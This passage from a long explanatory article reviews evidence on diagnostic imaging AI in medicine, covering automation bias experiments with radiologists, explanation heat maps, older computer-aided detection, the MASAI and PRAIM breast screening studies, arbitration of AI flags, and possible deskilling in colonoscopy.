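Shared registries could make this possible, but the Royal College's AI registry is so far mainly a directory. The College encourages departments to tell it when they start using a new product, so a hospital that finds a fault can look up others that use the same product and warn them. The registry doesn't show how accurate a product is, and it may not list every user because departments join voluntarily. The College also publishes audit templates that hospitals share, which could at least lead them to measure the same things.

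In September 2026, Sebin and Karaman Sebin still listed registries of AI safety events among the research the field needs. A registry would be most useful if it also recorded how many examinations each product had analyzed. Twenty reported misses would be alarming for a product used on 1,000 patients with the disease but reassuring for one used on 100,000, provided that hospitals looked equally hard for misses by both products.

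Pooling results can also hide a failure on one make of machine, as it would have done in the Swiss screening programme. A national registry that combined results from hundreds of hospitals could hide such failures on a larger scale. To prevent this, hospitals would have to record the scanner model and the software versions of both the scanner and the AI, which is more than the British inventory now requires.

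## What do clinicians do when the AI is wrong?

Most imaging AI is deployed on the assumption that a person will catch its errors. But a radiologist can miss a disease because the AI did not flag it (an error of omission), or accept a false alarm that she would have rejected on her own (an error of commission). Both are forms of automation bias and also occur with older kinds of automation, such as in aviation, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. She can also make the opposite mistake and overrule the AI when it is right.

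Hospitals can't easily count these errors in live use, because nobody knows what the radiologist would have decided without the AI. Researchers therefore run experiments in which radiologists read stored images with confirmed diagnoses, and their decisions don't affect patient care.

### Twelve wrong suggestions

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms and graded each one on BI-RADS, the standard scale for breast images. Next to each mammogram they saw a suggested grade that they believed came from an AI, but the researchers had chosen these grades themselves. The first ten suggested grades were all right, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. Of the other 40, 12 were wrong.

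| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 11 inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| 11 moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| 5 very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

*AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), a press release from the Radiological Society of North America, reports that even very experienced radiologists got more than half of the cases wrong when the AI's suggestion was wrong. This group had worked for more than 15 years on average. Inexperienced radiologists were especially likely to follow a suggestion that was too high.

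These falls overstate the harm done by wrong advice, because the radiologists never graded the images without suggestions. The inexperienced group probably got some of its 79.7% by copying right answers, so it might have scored lower unaided. A wrong grade also doesn't always change the patient's care. Grades 1 and 2, for example, both lead to routine screening.

The bias may not be specific to machines, either. In an earlier experiment by Gaube and colleagues, people wrote all the advice, but the researchers labeled some of it as coming from an AI. Wrong advice reduced accuracy regardless of its label, according to *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026).

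### When no mark appears

*Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026) studied errors of omission by tracking the eyes of ten NHS screening readers with a median of 14 years' experience. The readers judged 60 mammograms without AI and, six weeks later, the same 60 with a commercial product from Lunit, which marked any region scoring 10 or more out of 100. The team had picked the cases so that the AI would often be wrong. The AI missed 14 cancers and marked the mammograms of 14 healthy women.

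On the 14 cancers the AI missed, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it, or from about ten cancers to five or six. With the AI, the readers' eyes also settled on these images slightly less often, 0.44 times a second instead of 0.47. According to *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026), the team interprets this as reduced search effort. But a 6% drop seems too small to explain why readers missed nearly half the cancers they found alone. Some readers may have seen the tumour and dismissed it because the AI hadn't marked it.

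More surprisingly, on healthy women whom the AI had wrongly marked, the readers' median specificity rose from 21% without AI to 39% with it. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* shows one normal mammogram on which the AI had placed three marks. Six of the ten readers marked something suspicious on it without AI, but only two did with AI. The AI's highest score on that mammogram was 35 out of 100, which may have been low enough to reassure the readers.

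The readers may simply have become less willing to recall anyone in the second round, which would explain both the extra missed cancers and the drop in false alarms. Every reader did the unaided round first, so the experiment can't fully separate the effect of the AI from the effect of taking the test again. The test was also far from ordinary work. With a specificity of 21%, a typical reader wanted to recall 11 of the 14 healthy women, whereas the first reader in Aberdeen recalled about one woman in 20.

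Other evidence does suggest that AI changes where radiologists look. In an eye-tracking study reported in AuntMinnie's *AI helps radiologists focus on lesions more than entire breast on mammo*, radiologists with AI support spent more time on the areas it had flagged and less on the rest of the breast. This saves effort when the AI has marked the tumour but is risky when the tumour is somewhere else.

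### Accepting a false alarm

*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms* tested errors of commission, in which people follow incorrect AI output. Nine readers looked for aneurysms, bulges in an artery that can burst, on 20 brain scans with and without AI. Some of the AI's marks were false alarms, such as harmless variations in an artery's shape. On the scans with false alarms, inexperienced readers chose "unremarkable" in 19 of 30 ratings without AI but only 7 of 30 with it. The number fell from 18 to 14 for moderately experienced readers and stayed at 19 for very experienced readers. Each group had only three readers, so one unusually stubborn or suggestible person could have made much of the difference.

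Still, it makes sense that experience would protect better against false alarms than against missed findings. An experienced reader can examine the marked artery and recognise a harmless variant. When the AI marks nothing, she has to search the whole image as carefully as if the AI weren't there.

### How often would this happen in practice?

These experiments contained far more AI errors than a hospital would tolerate. The AI was wrong in 30% of Dratsch's main set and 47% of the eye-tracking cases. Such experiments can show that wrong advice changes decisions, and can compare groups of readers or ways of presenting the advice. But they can't show whether patients are better or worse off with the AI, because that also depends on how often the AI is wrong in practice and how much it helps when it is right.

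Suppose that, as in the eye-tracking study, radiologists find 71% of the cancers the AI misses when they work alone and 39% when they work with it. For the cancers the AI flags, assume hypothetical rates of 85% alone and 92% with the AI. If the AI misses 10% of all cancers, using it raises the radiologists' overall sensitivity from 83.6% to 86.7%. If it misses 30%, using it lowers their sensitivity from 80.8% to 76.1%. The two effects cancel out when the AI misses about 18%.

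So an AI that helps at first could start to do harm if an X-ray upgrade made it miss more cancers, because radiologists would not make up for the extra misses. Hall quotes an editorial on the eye-tracking study in which Paola Clauser of the Medical University of Vienna gives a similar warning. She says that even experienced radiologists who are used to a good AI might overlook a change in its performance after a software update.

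In a trial reported in *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), eight pathologists, who diagnose disease from tissue, made 5,264 diagnoses with AI. The AI was wrong in only 120 of them (2.3%). In 12 cases, a pathologist who had been right without the AI switched to its wrong answer. In 477 cases, a pathologist who had been wrong without the AI gave the right answer with it.

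The pathologists were not especially resistant to bad advice. Without the AI, they had been wrong in 81 of the 120 cases, so they had been right in at most 39. They abandoned the right answer in 12 of those, or at least 31%. The damage was small because the AI seldom gave them bad advice on cases they had gotten right.

Tests in which the AI is often wrong could also understate the danger, because radiologists have good reason to check an AI that fails in every third case but may see less reason to check one that has succeeded for months. Time pressure could matter too. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue images. In 38 of 560 assessments with AI, they abandoned a correct judgement for the AI's wrong one, and in 29 they replaced a wrong judgement with the AI's correct one. Time pressure did not make automation bias more common, but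 it seemed to make the resulting errors larger.

### Overruling the AI when it is right

When Kelly and colleagues simulated Google's AI as a second reader, they counted the extra cancers before arbitration. Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, tested whether those cancers would still be detected after arbitration. Using stored mammograms from 45,602 women at two London services, they compared the decisions of the two original human readers with an arrangement in which Google's AI replaced the second reader. In both arrangements, pairs drawn from a group of 22 readers made a new decision on each case that needed arbitration. They arbitrated 8,732 cases, 5,283 of them in the arrangement with AI.

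The table shows how many cancers each arrangement flagged before arbitration and how many remained after it.

| How the cancer came to light | Cancers | Two humans: before → after | Human and AI: before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the original screening visit | 352 | 352 → 326 | 349 → 325 |
| As an interval cancer | 136 | 21 → 8 | 44 → 12 |
| At the next screening round | 235 | 30 → 13 | 80 → 19 |
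| All | 723 | 403 → 347 | 473 → 356 |

Before arbitration, a human reader and the AI together had flagged 70 more cancers than two human readers. After arbitration, the difference was nine, which could be due to chance. With AI, arbitration lowered sensitivity for interval cancers from 32.4% to 8.8%. Replacing the second reader with AI cut reading time by roughly 40% without reducing accuracy, but it did not lead to earlier diagnosis.

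The arbitrators overruled the AI in 93 cases where it had flagged a woman who did have cancer, and 80 of these cancers were found only between screening visits or at the next one. Not all of these decisions were clear mistakes. Warren and colleagues could check the AI's marks for 84 of the women. In 36 of these cases, the AI had marked the wrong place, so the arbitrators had good reason to reject the mark. In 24, it had marked the cancer and nothing else. In the other 24, it had marked a cancer but also marked something else or missed a second cancer.

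The arbitrators also dismissed 2,307 of the AI's 3,124 false alarms. Of all 2,400 flags they dismissed, about 4% belonged to women who had cancer or developed it within 39 months, compared with 1.6% of all the women in the study. A dismissed flag was therefore still weak evidence of cancer. Warren and colleagues mention that a service could invite these women back early, instead of either recalling them immediately or having them wait three years.

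Several things may have made the arbitrators sceptical. About three quarters of the 93 women had earlier mammograms, compared with half of all the women whose cases went to arbitration with AI. The arbitrators, unlike the AI, could compare the old and new images, so they may have dismissed a spot because it hadn't changed. The AI also placed more than twice as many wrong marks on these 93 cases as on cancer cases in general, and it gave no score or reason for any mark. Only one of the 22 readers had used AI before.

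Distrust of the AI is probably only part of the explanation. The arbitrators dismissed 59% of the interval and next-round cancers that at least one of two human readers had flagged, compared with 75% with AI. Arbitrators reject most faint early signs of cancer, even when a colleague flags them.

*Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* (Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues, 2026) tested distrust more directly. Four radiologists in France reviewed marks that either another radiologist or a commercial AI had placed on mammograms from 220 women, and the researchers randomly chose whether to reveal who or what had made the marks. When first readings were equally accurate, the odds of a correct final decision were about twice as high if the reading came from the AI. Revealing the source raised the share of cases with a corrected error from 13.6% to 19.1%. The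 radiologists mainly corrected false alarms, but they also dismissed 13 cancers that the AI had marked correctly.

### Who benefits from the advice?

*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) found that a research model's predictions did not improve radiologists' performance on average. In the study, 227 radiologists read stored chest X-rays with and without the predictions. Measured against the combined opinion of five experts, the model had an AUC of 0.85 and did better than 78% of the radiologists. The study also provides some of the best data on whether AI mainly helps weaker or less experienced radiologists, in which case a hospital could give it only to them.

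The radiologists moved their estimates about 18% closer to the AI's predictions. They did better with the predictions than without them when the AI gave a high-confidence prediction that a disease was absent, and worse when its prediction was uncertain. They also did worse with the predictions when they were already confident that a disease was absent. These gains and losses roughly cancelled out.

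Agarwal and colleagues attribute the pattern to two mistakes by the radiologists. They gave the AI's prediction too little weight, which the team calls automation neglect. They also treated the prediction as independent of their own judgement, although both were based on the same X-ray. According to the team's model, the first mistake alone could only make the AI less useful, while the second can make radiologists perform worse than they would without it.

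Suppose 10% of patients have a disease, so the odds are 1 to 9. A radiologist sees a faint shadow that triples the odds to 3 to 9, a probability of 25%. The AI also reports 25%, based entirely on the same shadow. Its report adds no new information, so her estimate should stay at 25%. If she treats the report as independent evidence, she triples the odds again and arrives at 50%. If she also gives it only half the weight that independent evidence would deserve, she multiplies the odds by √3 instead of 3 and arrives at 37%. Underweighting the AI reduces her error here, but when the AI detects something she missed, it makes her underuse that information.

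Yu, Moehring and colleagues (2024), in *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists*, used data on 140 of these radiologists to look for traits that predict who benefits from AI. Years of experience, specialising in chest imaging, having used AI before and skill did not predict benefit. Weaker radiologists seemed to gain the most when the team measured skill and benefit on the same cases, but the relationship disappeared when the team used separate cases for the two measurements. The apparent relationship was a statistical illusion, because somebody who does unusually badly on a case by chance will probably do better the next time, with or without AI.

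Martin (2026), in *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI*, reanalysed the data on all 227 radiologists and found that, among those whose confidence matched their accuracy equally well, the less accurate gained more from AI. Radiologists with more realistic confidence also gained more than others who were equally accurate. These differences were mostly under one percentage point, and the average gain across 15 findings was half a point, from 90.1% to 90.6%. Several other versions of the analysis gave uncertain results, so a hospital could not safely use these traits to decide who gets the software.

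The quality of the AI's advice mattered more. In Yu and colleagues' analysis, when the AI's probability was within 20 points of the experts', radiologists' estimates improved by 0.7 points on average. When it was off by more than 80 points, which was rare, their estimates got worse by about 17 points.

Radiologists also differ in how readily they accept AI advice in clinical practice. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues found that in the American hospital system that introduced software for detecting blood clots in the lungs, some radiologists rejected half of its flags while others accepted nearly all. Two patients with the same scan and the same AI result could therefore receive different diagnoses depending on which radiologist read the scan.

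### Do explanations expose a faulty model?

A natural remedy is to show clinicians why the AI reached its answer, so that they can reject the answer if the reason is bad. In 2023, Sarah Jabbour and her colleagues at the University of Michigan tested this with hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. Each clinician read nine written cases with chest X-rays and judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease had caused the patient's breathing to fail. Some of the AI predictions came from deliberately biased models. According to The Hospitalist, 226 clinicians saw the predictions with explanations and 231 without.

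Healthcare IT News' *JAMA research* reports that the explanations did not help clinicians recognise the biased models. One reason, Jabbour says in the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, is that a clinician has to understand both the explanation and what it communicates. This is hard with the usual heat map, which doesn't show what the model found in the highlighted area.

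A newer experiment by Filippo Pesapane's team in Milan suggests the opposite. Six radiologists read 200 mammograms alone, then with AI, then with AI and heat maps, waiting at least a month between rounds. The researchers had secretly changed 30% of the AI's recommendations by one grade. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* reports that radiologists who saw the AI's advice first followed the altered recommendations in 36.1% of cases without heat maps and 17.8% with them.

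That is a large effect, but it may not carry over to real errors. The researchers altered the recommendation, not the model's analysis of the image, so the heat map may sometimes have contradicted the false advice. When a model makes a real error, its heat map shows the evidence that led to it, which could make the error more convincing. In addition, the radiologists saw the heat maps in the last round, after reading the same mammograms twice.

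The benefit is smaller with real predictions. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans. AI raised their accuracy from 82.5% to 87.7%. Adding a heat map raised it to 88.5%, but that further gain could be due to chance.

### Changing how the advice arrives

In an experiment by Pesapane, radiologists who formed their own opinion before seeing the AI's still changed their answer to match wrong advice in 33.9% of cases, only two percentage points less than when they saw the advice first. Despite this small benefit, Pesapane calls reading first the easiest available protection against anchoring on the AI's answer in *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?* Participants in *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* also read X-rays before seeing the AI's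 feedback. Their accuracy rose by 13.4 points when the AI was right and fell by 4.8 when it was wrong. Among students, the fall was 9.6 points.

Both experiments tested whether people abandon a decision, which is only part of the problem. Reading the image before seeing the AI's marks might do more to prevent errors of omission, because the radiologist would have to search the whole image before learning that the AI had marked nothing. Conti, Capetti and colleagues report in *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias* that radiologists in the Swedish MASAI trial read each mammogram first without the AI's marks and then with them. This takes time, however, and a radiologist in a hurry could rush the first reading.

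Dratsch suggests showing how confident the AI is. The radiologists in Agarwal's study saw the AI's probabilities and still did worse when it was uncertain. Hiding uncertain predictions might therefore work better than labelling them, provided the screen makes clear that the AI is giving no prediction. If the screen only showed no marks, radiologists could think the AI had found nothing suspicious. Showing a score next to each mark has the same limitation, because a tumour the AI has missed has no mark and so no score.

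Training hasn't solved the problem so far. Agarwal's radiologists received written instructions, a video, figures on the AI's accuracy and 50 examples, and had to pass a comprehension test. Warren's readers watched a ten-minute video and studied 100 cases with the answers. Warren and colleagues suggest telling readers which flags turned out to be cancer. In a screening service this feedback could take years to arrive, but a hospital could train its readers on old cases, including some that its own AI got wrong.

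Dratsch and Jessie Gommers, who led the other eye-tracking study, also recommend making radiologists feel accountable for their decisions. Agarwal and colleagues offered some radiologists money for accuracy, which did not significantly change the effect of AI. But a financial incentive is a poor substitute for feeling responsible to a patient, so accountability remains largely untested.

Taib and colleagues recommend designing the AI to miss as little as possible, since readers can dismiss its false alarms. They add that this should not increase the number of marks, because reading took 34 seconds with four or more marks and 25 seconds with none. Meeting both aims requires a more accurate AI. In the invented screening example with two thresholds, the lower one catches eight more cancers but also flags 248 more healthy women, so only one in 32 of the extra flags is correct. The London arbitrators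 dismissed many correct flags even though a larger share of the AI's flags there were correct.

Yu and colleagues' results for chest X-rays suggest the opposite. Radiologists' estimates got about three points worse when the AI's probability was 20 to 40 points too high, but improved by nearly three points when it was 20 to 40 points too low. The radiologists' own estimates may have been too high, so that a low prediction pulled them towards the right answer. A threshold that suits breast screening could therefore be wrong for another task.

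Agarwal and colleagues propose a more radical change. They calculate that most cases should go either to a radiologist who doesn't see the AI's prediction or to the AI alone, and few to a radiologist assisted by AI. A radiologist who never sees the prediction can't be misled by it. But no human would look at the cases that go to the AI alone, and the calculations depend on the AI staying as accurate as it was in the experiment.

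## What happens to care once the AI is in routine use?

Reader experiments isolate how a radiologist responds to an AI's advice. In a clinic, the outcome also depends on how many patients are ill, which images get a second look and what happens when the AI and a person disagree. An earlier generation of breast imaging software, which predated today's neural networks, had promising test results but performed less well in practice.

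### Computer-aided detection

In 1998, the FDA approved computer-aided detection (CAD) software for mammography, which marked suspicious spots for a radiologist to check. Engineers had chosen the features it looked for, whereas a neural network learns them from images. Reader studies suggested that the marks helped radiologists find more cancers, and clinics across the United States adopted CAD.

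In an early study, *Comparison of standard and double reading and computer-aided detection (CAD)*, 19 radiologists read the stored mammograms of 120 women, both with and without CAD. Of these women, 31 had developed an interval cancer after a normal result. The radiologists identified the cancer in 42.1% of readings with CAD and 32.2% without it. They also recalled healthy women in 23.9% of readings with CAD and 16.9% without it.

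In the test, this meant 58 more correct recalls and 118 more false alarms, or about two extra false alarms for each extra correct recall. But about a quarter of the women had cancer. In a clinic where 5 in 1,000 have it, the same changes would bring about 140 extra false alarms for each extra cancer found. Readers had also already missed the cancers in the test, so the software had more room to help than usual.

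In *Variable size computer-aided detection prompts and mammography film reader decisions*, the detection software placed 340 marks, and only 18 of them were on a cancer. It marked 64% of the mammograms, and readers recalled healthy women more often when their mammograms were marked. The marks may have influenced the readers, or the software may have marked harmless features that the readers would have found suspicious anyway.

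Joshua Fenton's team then studied CAD in routine use, drawing on 429,345 mammograms from 43 American facilities between 1998 and 2002, when seven of the facilities introduced the software. According to NEJM Clinician, specificity fell from 90.2% to 87.2% after CAD was introduced, or about 30 more false alarms per 1,000 women without cancer. The share of positive results that were actually cancer fell from 4.1% to 3.2%. MDedge's *Computer-Aided Detection Cut Mammogram Accuracy* adds that biopsies increased and overall accuracy fell. In 2015, a study led by Constance Lehman also found no improvement in accuracy, this time with digital mammography.

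Gromet's group, however, found that CAD raised a single reader's sensitivity with only a small increase in recalls, according to AuntMinnie's *Study finds that CAD improves mammography's sensitivity*. So some practices may have used CAD well, but the gains in the reader studies did not carry over to American clinics in general.

### A randomised trial in Sweden

The best evidence on current AI in live use comes from the MASAI trial, which randomly assigned 105,934 Swedish women to screening with AI or to ordinary double reading. In the AI group, the software scored every mammogram and marked suspicious findings for the radiologists. Two radiologists read the mammograms with the highest scores, and one read the rest.

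A person still read every mammogram, but the number of readings fell by 44%. That is a drop from the two per woman required by double reading to about 1.1, so nearly nine in ten women had one reading instead of two.

The trial's main purpose was to find out whether this saving would lead to more missed cancers. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) report the final results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading*. The detection rates in the first row come from *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*.

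| | With AI | Double reading without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Invasive interval cancers | 75 | 89 |
| Interval cancers of more aggressive types | 43 | 59 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The team had decided in advance that AI-supported screening would count as "non-inferior" if they could rule out a rise of more than 20% in the interval cancer rate. The rate with AI was 0.88 times the rate without it, with a plausible range of 0.65 to 1.18. The upper end of that range is an 18% rise, so the trial established non-inferiority.

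Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reported "12 per cent fewer interval cancers". The figure correctly describes the two counts but overstates what the trial showed. The counts differed by 11 cancers, and with counts of this size, chance typically moves the difference by about 13. Per million women screened, the plausible range runs from about 620 fewer interval cancers to about 320 more. A trial would need about 1.2 million women to have an 80% chance of detecting a true reduction of 12%.

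The same caution applies to the more aggressive interval cancers, which fell from 59 to 43. If AI made no difference, a gap at least that large would still occur by chance about one time in nine. The team also compared several types of cancer, which makes it more likely that at least one would show a gap by chance.

Still, a real reduction in interval cancers is plausible. *Ten Years* describes a Swedish study that ran AI on the earlier mammograms of 429 women with interval cancers. The study estimated that AI could lower the interval cancer rate by 19% at a threshold that recalls 10% of women, and by 11% at one that recalls 4%. But the AI can only prevent an interval cancer if radiologists act on what it marks, and the arbitrators in London often did not.

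The rise in sensitivity is harder to attribute to chance, but it comes mostly from the cancers found at screening. The published percentages imply that screening found about 338 cancers with AI and 262 without, a difference of 76. The AI group had 11 fewer interval cancers. Many of the remaining 65 extra cancers would probably have been found at the next screening or later, and earlier treatment may help those women. Others may be overdiagnosed. If AI mainly leads to earlier diagnosis, the women in the AI group should have fewer cancers at their next screening than the women screened without AI.

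MASAI's result also includes any harm from radiologists deferring to the AI, a danger that reader experiments can only suggest. A radiologist who read a mammogram alone probably knew that the AI had given it a lower score, and may have searched less carefully. If she and the AI both missed a cancer and it surfaced within two years, it counted as an interval cancer. Any such harm was too small to push the interval cancer rate above the margin.

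However, the trial tested one product with one reading procedure in one country. Kristina Lång, who led it, says that many Swedish regions have started using AI and that there is "a rather low bar to get started", since it mostly means connecting the software to existing computer systems. In Aberdeen, an X-ray upgrade roughly tripled Mia's recall rate, which suggests that a region would also have to check its thresholds at the start and after every upgrade.

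### When radiologists choose the cases

Germany's PRAIM study covered 463,094 women, more than four times as many as MASAI, at 12 screening sites, but it was not randomized. Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues describe it in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*. Radiologists decided case by case whether to open a mammogram in software with AI or in their usual software. The AI came from Vara, where Bunk works. A woman counted as part of the AI group if at least one of her two readers had used the AI software.

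The product tagged the least suspicious examinations as "normal" in the worklist. If a radiologist judged an examination unsuspicious but the AI rated it highly suspicious, a "safety net" alert also prompted her to look again at a particular spot.

Because Vara's AI processed all the examinations, including those that radiologists read without seeing its results, the team could compare the two groups and found that they differed.

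| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Examinations tagged "normal" | 59.4% | 53.3% |
| Cancers found per 1,000, raw | 6.4 | 6.0 |
| Cancers found per 1,000, adjusted | 6.7 | 5.7 |
| Recalls per 1,000, raw | 44.5 | 38.4 |
| Recalls per 1,000, adjusted | 37.4 | 38.3 |

Radiologists had used the AI more for examinations that it classified as normal. A radiologist might, for example, have read the easy cases with the AI and the difficult ones in the software she knew better. Women whose examinations were read without AI would then have had more cancer to find, which would make the AI look less useful than it was. Radiologists who recall many women may also have chosen the AI more often, which would make the AI appear to cause recalls.

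Eisemann and colleagues adjusted for the AI's assessment of each examination and for which radiologists had read it. This raised the estimated gain in cancers found from about 8% to 17.6%, and turned a 16% increase in recalls into a 2.5% decrease. The adjustment is reasonable, but it can't correct for unrecorded factors, such as a radiologist's hunch that a case needed her usual software. As a check, the team repeated the analysis with a placebo in place of the AI and found an effect of 0.8%. That is close to the zero they hoped for, but the plausible range runs from −9.9% to 11.6%, so bias could still explain much of the 17.6%.

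The type of cancer matters too. Radiologists found one extra cancer per 1,000 women with AI, and about 0.6 per 1,000 were still confined to the milk ducts. Detection of invasive cancers rose by 7.8%, which could be due to chance, and radiologists found fewer of the most abnormal invasive cancers with AI than without it (0.6 against 0.8 per 1,000). In MASAI, by contrast, the extra cancers were mostly small invasive ones, according to Lund University.

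The safety net showed radiologists an alert in fewer than 1% of examinations, whereas CAD had marked most mammograms. Radiologists accepted 1,077 of the 2,233 alerts, which led to 204 cancer diagnoses, about an eighth of the cancers found in the AI group. Because the alerts appeared only after a radiologist had made a decision, they also couldn't discourage her from searching the image.

The "normal" tag could make radiologists less careful, since they see it before they read the examination. They spent a median of 16 seconds on tagged examinations and 30 seconds on those with neither a tag nor an alert. In the AI group, they found cancer in 20 of 154,891 tagged examinations, or 1.3 per 10,000. In the other group, where they could not see the tag, they found cancer in 25 of 107,164 tagged examinations, or 2.3 per 10,000. The counts are small and the groups differed in other ways, but the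 gap is what one would expect if the tag had this effect.

The team also calculated what would have happened if nobody had read the 56.7% of examinations that were tagged. The AI group would still have found 16.7% more cancers than the other group, with 15% fewer recalls. But the calculation leaves out interval cancers, so it doesn't count tumours that both the AI and the radiologists missed. This omission matters more now that Vara has a certified product that reports normal mammograms without a radiologist directly reviewing them.

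### Thresholds and arbitration

*Ten Years* pools PRAIM with four smaller studies that also lacked random assignment, and finds 22% more cancers with AI. PRAIM's data give good reason to distrust this figure, because they show that radiologists chose which cases to read with AI. *Ten Years* questions the figure partly because it is larger than the 13% from pooling MASAI with two other prospective studies. That reason is weaker. *Ten Years* also advises against using the 13%, because the three studies used AI in different ways, and MASAI alone found 29% more cancers.

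With AI, recalls fell by about a fifth in a Danish programme and an American practice, rose by 13% in a Spanish programme and hardly changed in PRAIM. *Ten Years* concludes that the direction of the change depends on where a programme sets its threshold and how it settles disagreements, "not on the algorithm". Ruling out the algorithm goes too far, because the programmes also used different products, but studies that hold the product constant support the rest of the conclusion.

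In Aberdeen, de Vries and colleagues used Mia live as an extra reader, which could send a mammogram for one more human review. At the threshold they used, Mia flagged 1,345 women, or 12.4%. Reviewers recalled 55 of them, and 11 had cancer. A stricter threshold would have flagged a third fewer women (896) and led to 45 recalls, but found one fewer cancer. Most of the extra reviews took no longer than a routine reading, about a minute, so a service with enough staff might reasonably prefer the lower threshold.

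The reviewers in Aberdeen dismissed more than half of the flags after comparing them with each woman's earlier mammograms. Warren and colleagues found that arbitration in London dismissed false alarms but also some real cancers that Google's AI had flagged.

A programme also chooses how much work the AI saves when it decides how many mammograms skip a second reader. The reductions in workload in *Ten Years* range from 38% to 63%, and they depend on that choice, which is why the review does not average them. *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening* (Sossavi, Roy and Molière, 2026) averaged the effects on cancer detection and recalls over 13 studies and 1.03 million examinations, and found almost no change in either. A programme can learn little from that average, because it combines arrangements that found more cancers with others that mainly saved work.

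Announcements tend to report the most attractive way of using AI. University of Glasgow's *Pioneering study finds AI increases cancer detection by more than 10 percent* (2026) describes how the Aberdeen team compared 17 ways, using simulation and with help from staff at Mia's developer. The UK's national screening committee does not recommend AI for breast screening, and a larger British trial called EDITH is planned.

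### Colonoscopy without the AI

These screening studies mostly measure how clinicians perform while the AI is available. A hospital also needs to know how they would manage during an outage, or when images fail to reach the software, as happened in Aberdeen. If clinicians lose skill by relying on AI, the human check will be weaker when the hospital has to depend on it.

The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI products analyze the live video and mark possible growths on the screen. Doctors who find adenomas in a larger share of their patients tend to prevent more cancers, so hospitals use this share, the adenoma detection rate, to judge quality.

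Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that introduced AI in late 2021. After that, the AI switched on or off automatically according to the date, so the doctors could not choose which patients to use it for. The doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of 795 patients in the three months before the AI arrived, and in 22.4% of the 648 patients they examined without it in roughly the three months afterwards. This fall of 6.0 percentage points (plausible range 1.6 to 10.5) persisted after adjustment for patients' age and sex.

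At about the same time, on 1 January 2022, Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme, and the centres used the free capacity for patients on their waiting lists. They did 1,382 diagnostic colonoscopies in the second period, compared with 795 in the first. The new patients may have had fewer adenomas, or the doctors may have hurried. The team had no data on how long each examination took.

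In the second period, doctors using the AI found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, which was also below the original 28.4%, although that difference could be due to chance. A change in patients or pace could explain this pattern, because it would lower detection both with and without the AI. A loss of skill that the AI only partly made up for would have the same effect, so these results can't show which explanation is right. The largest fall was at the centre with the highest initial rate, 39.7%, and may partly reflect an unusually good few months followed by ordinary ones. The number of advanced adenomas found per patient did not change.

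If the loss of skill is real, comparisons between care with and without AI can overstate the benefit of AI. After the AI was introduced, it seems to raise detection from 22.4% to 25.3%, but even the higher rate is no improvement on the period before it arrived. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that some randomised trials of AI in colonoscopy may have exaggerated its benefit because the doctors in the comparison group had grown used to it. The same could be true of PRAIM, where a typical radiologist read some mammograms with AI and others without.

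In a letter with the same title, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) object to treating the result as a reason to avoid AI. They argue that doctors may have shifted their attention to other parts of the job, such as exposing more of the bowel wall, and that this is harmful only if hospitals let the necessary human skills disappear. They recommend measuring performance separately with and without AI, and regularly scheduling work with the AI switched off. Budzyń and colleagues replied to this and other letters by calling their study "hypothesis-generating" and asking for better trials.

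A prospective Norwegian study has since found no such loss. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. The six experienced doctors found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more in 28.3% of patients before the AI, 26.7% with it and 27.2% after its removal. For the seven inexperienced doctors, the figures were 31.9%, 39.5% and 36.3%, but the increase from before the AI to after its removal disappeared once the statistical model accounted for which doctor did each examination.

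Both studies may be right. The Polish doctors were switching between days with and without AI, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it, so they may have had time to regain old habits. The Norwegian study also left out the smallest polyps. If doctors who rely on AI mainly overlook tiny adenomas, only the Polish study would show it. The Norwegian result is also too imprecise to rule out a moderate loss. For the experienced doctors, its plausible range includes a fall from 28.3% to about 23%.

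*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) reports on one Japanese centre where half of the endoscopy rooms had AI for three years. Detection in the rooms without AI did not decline, which is also reassuring about doctors' skill. However, doctors may have improved with experience over that time, which could hide a loss caused by the AI.

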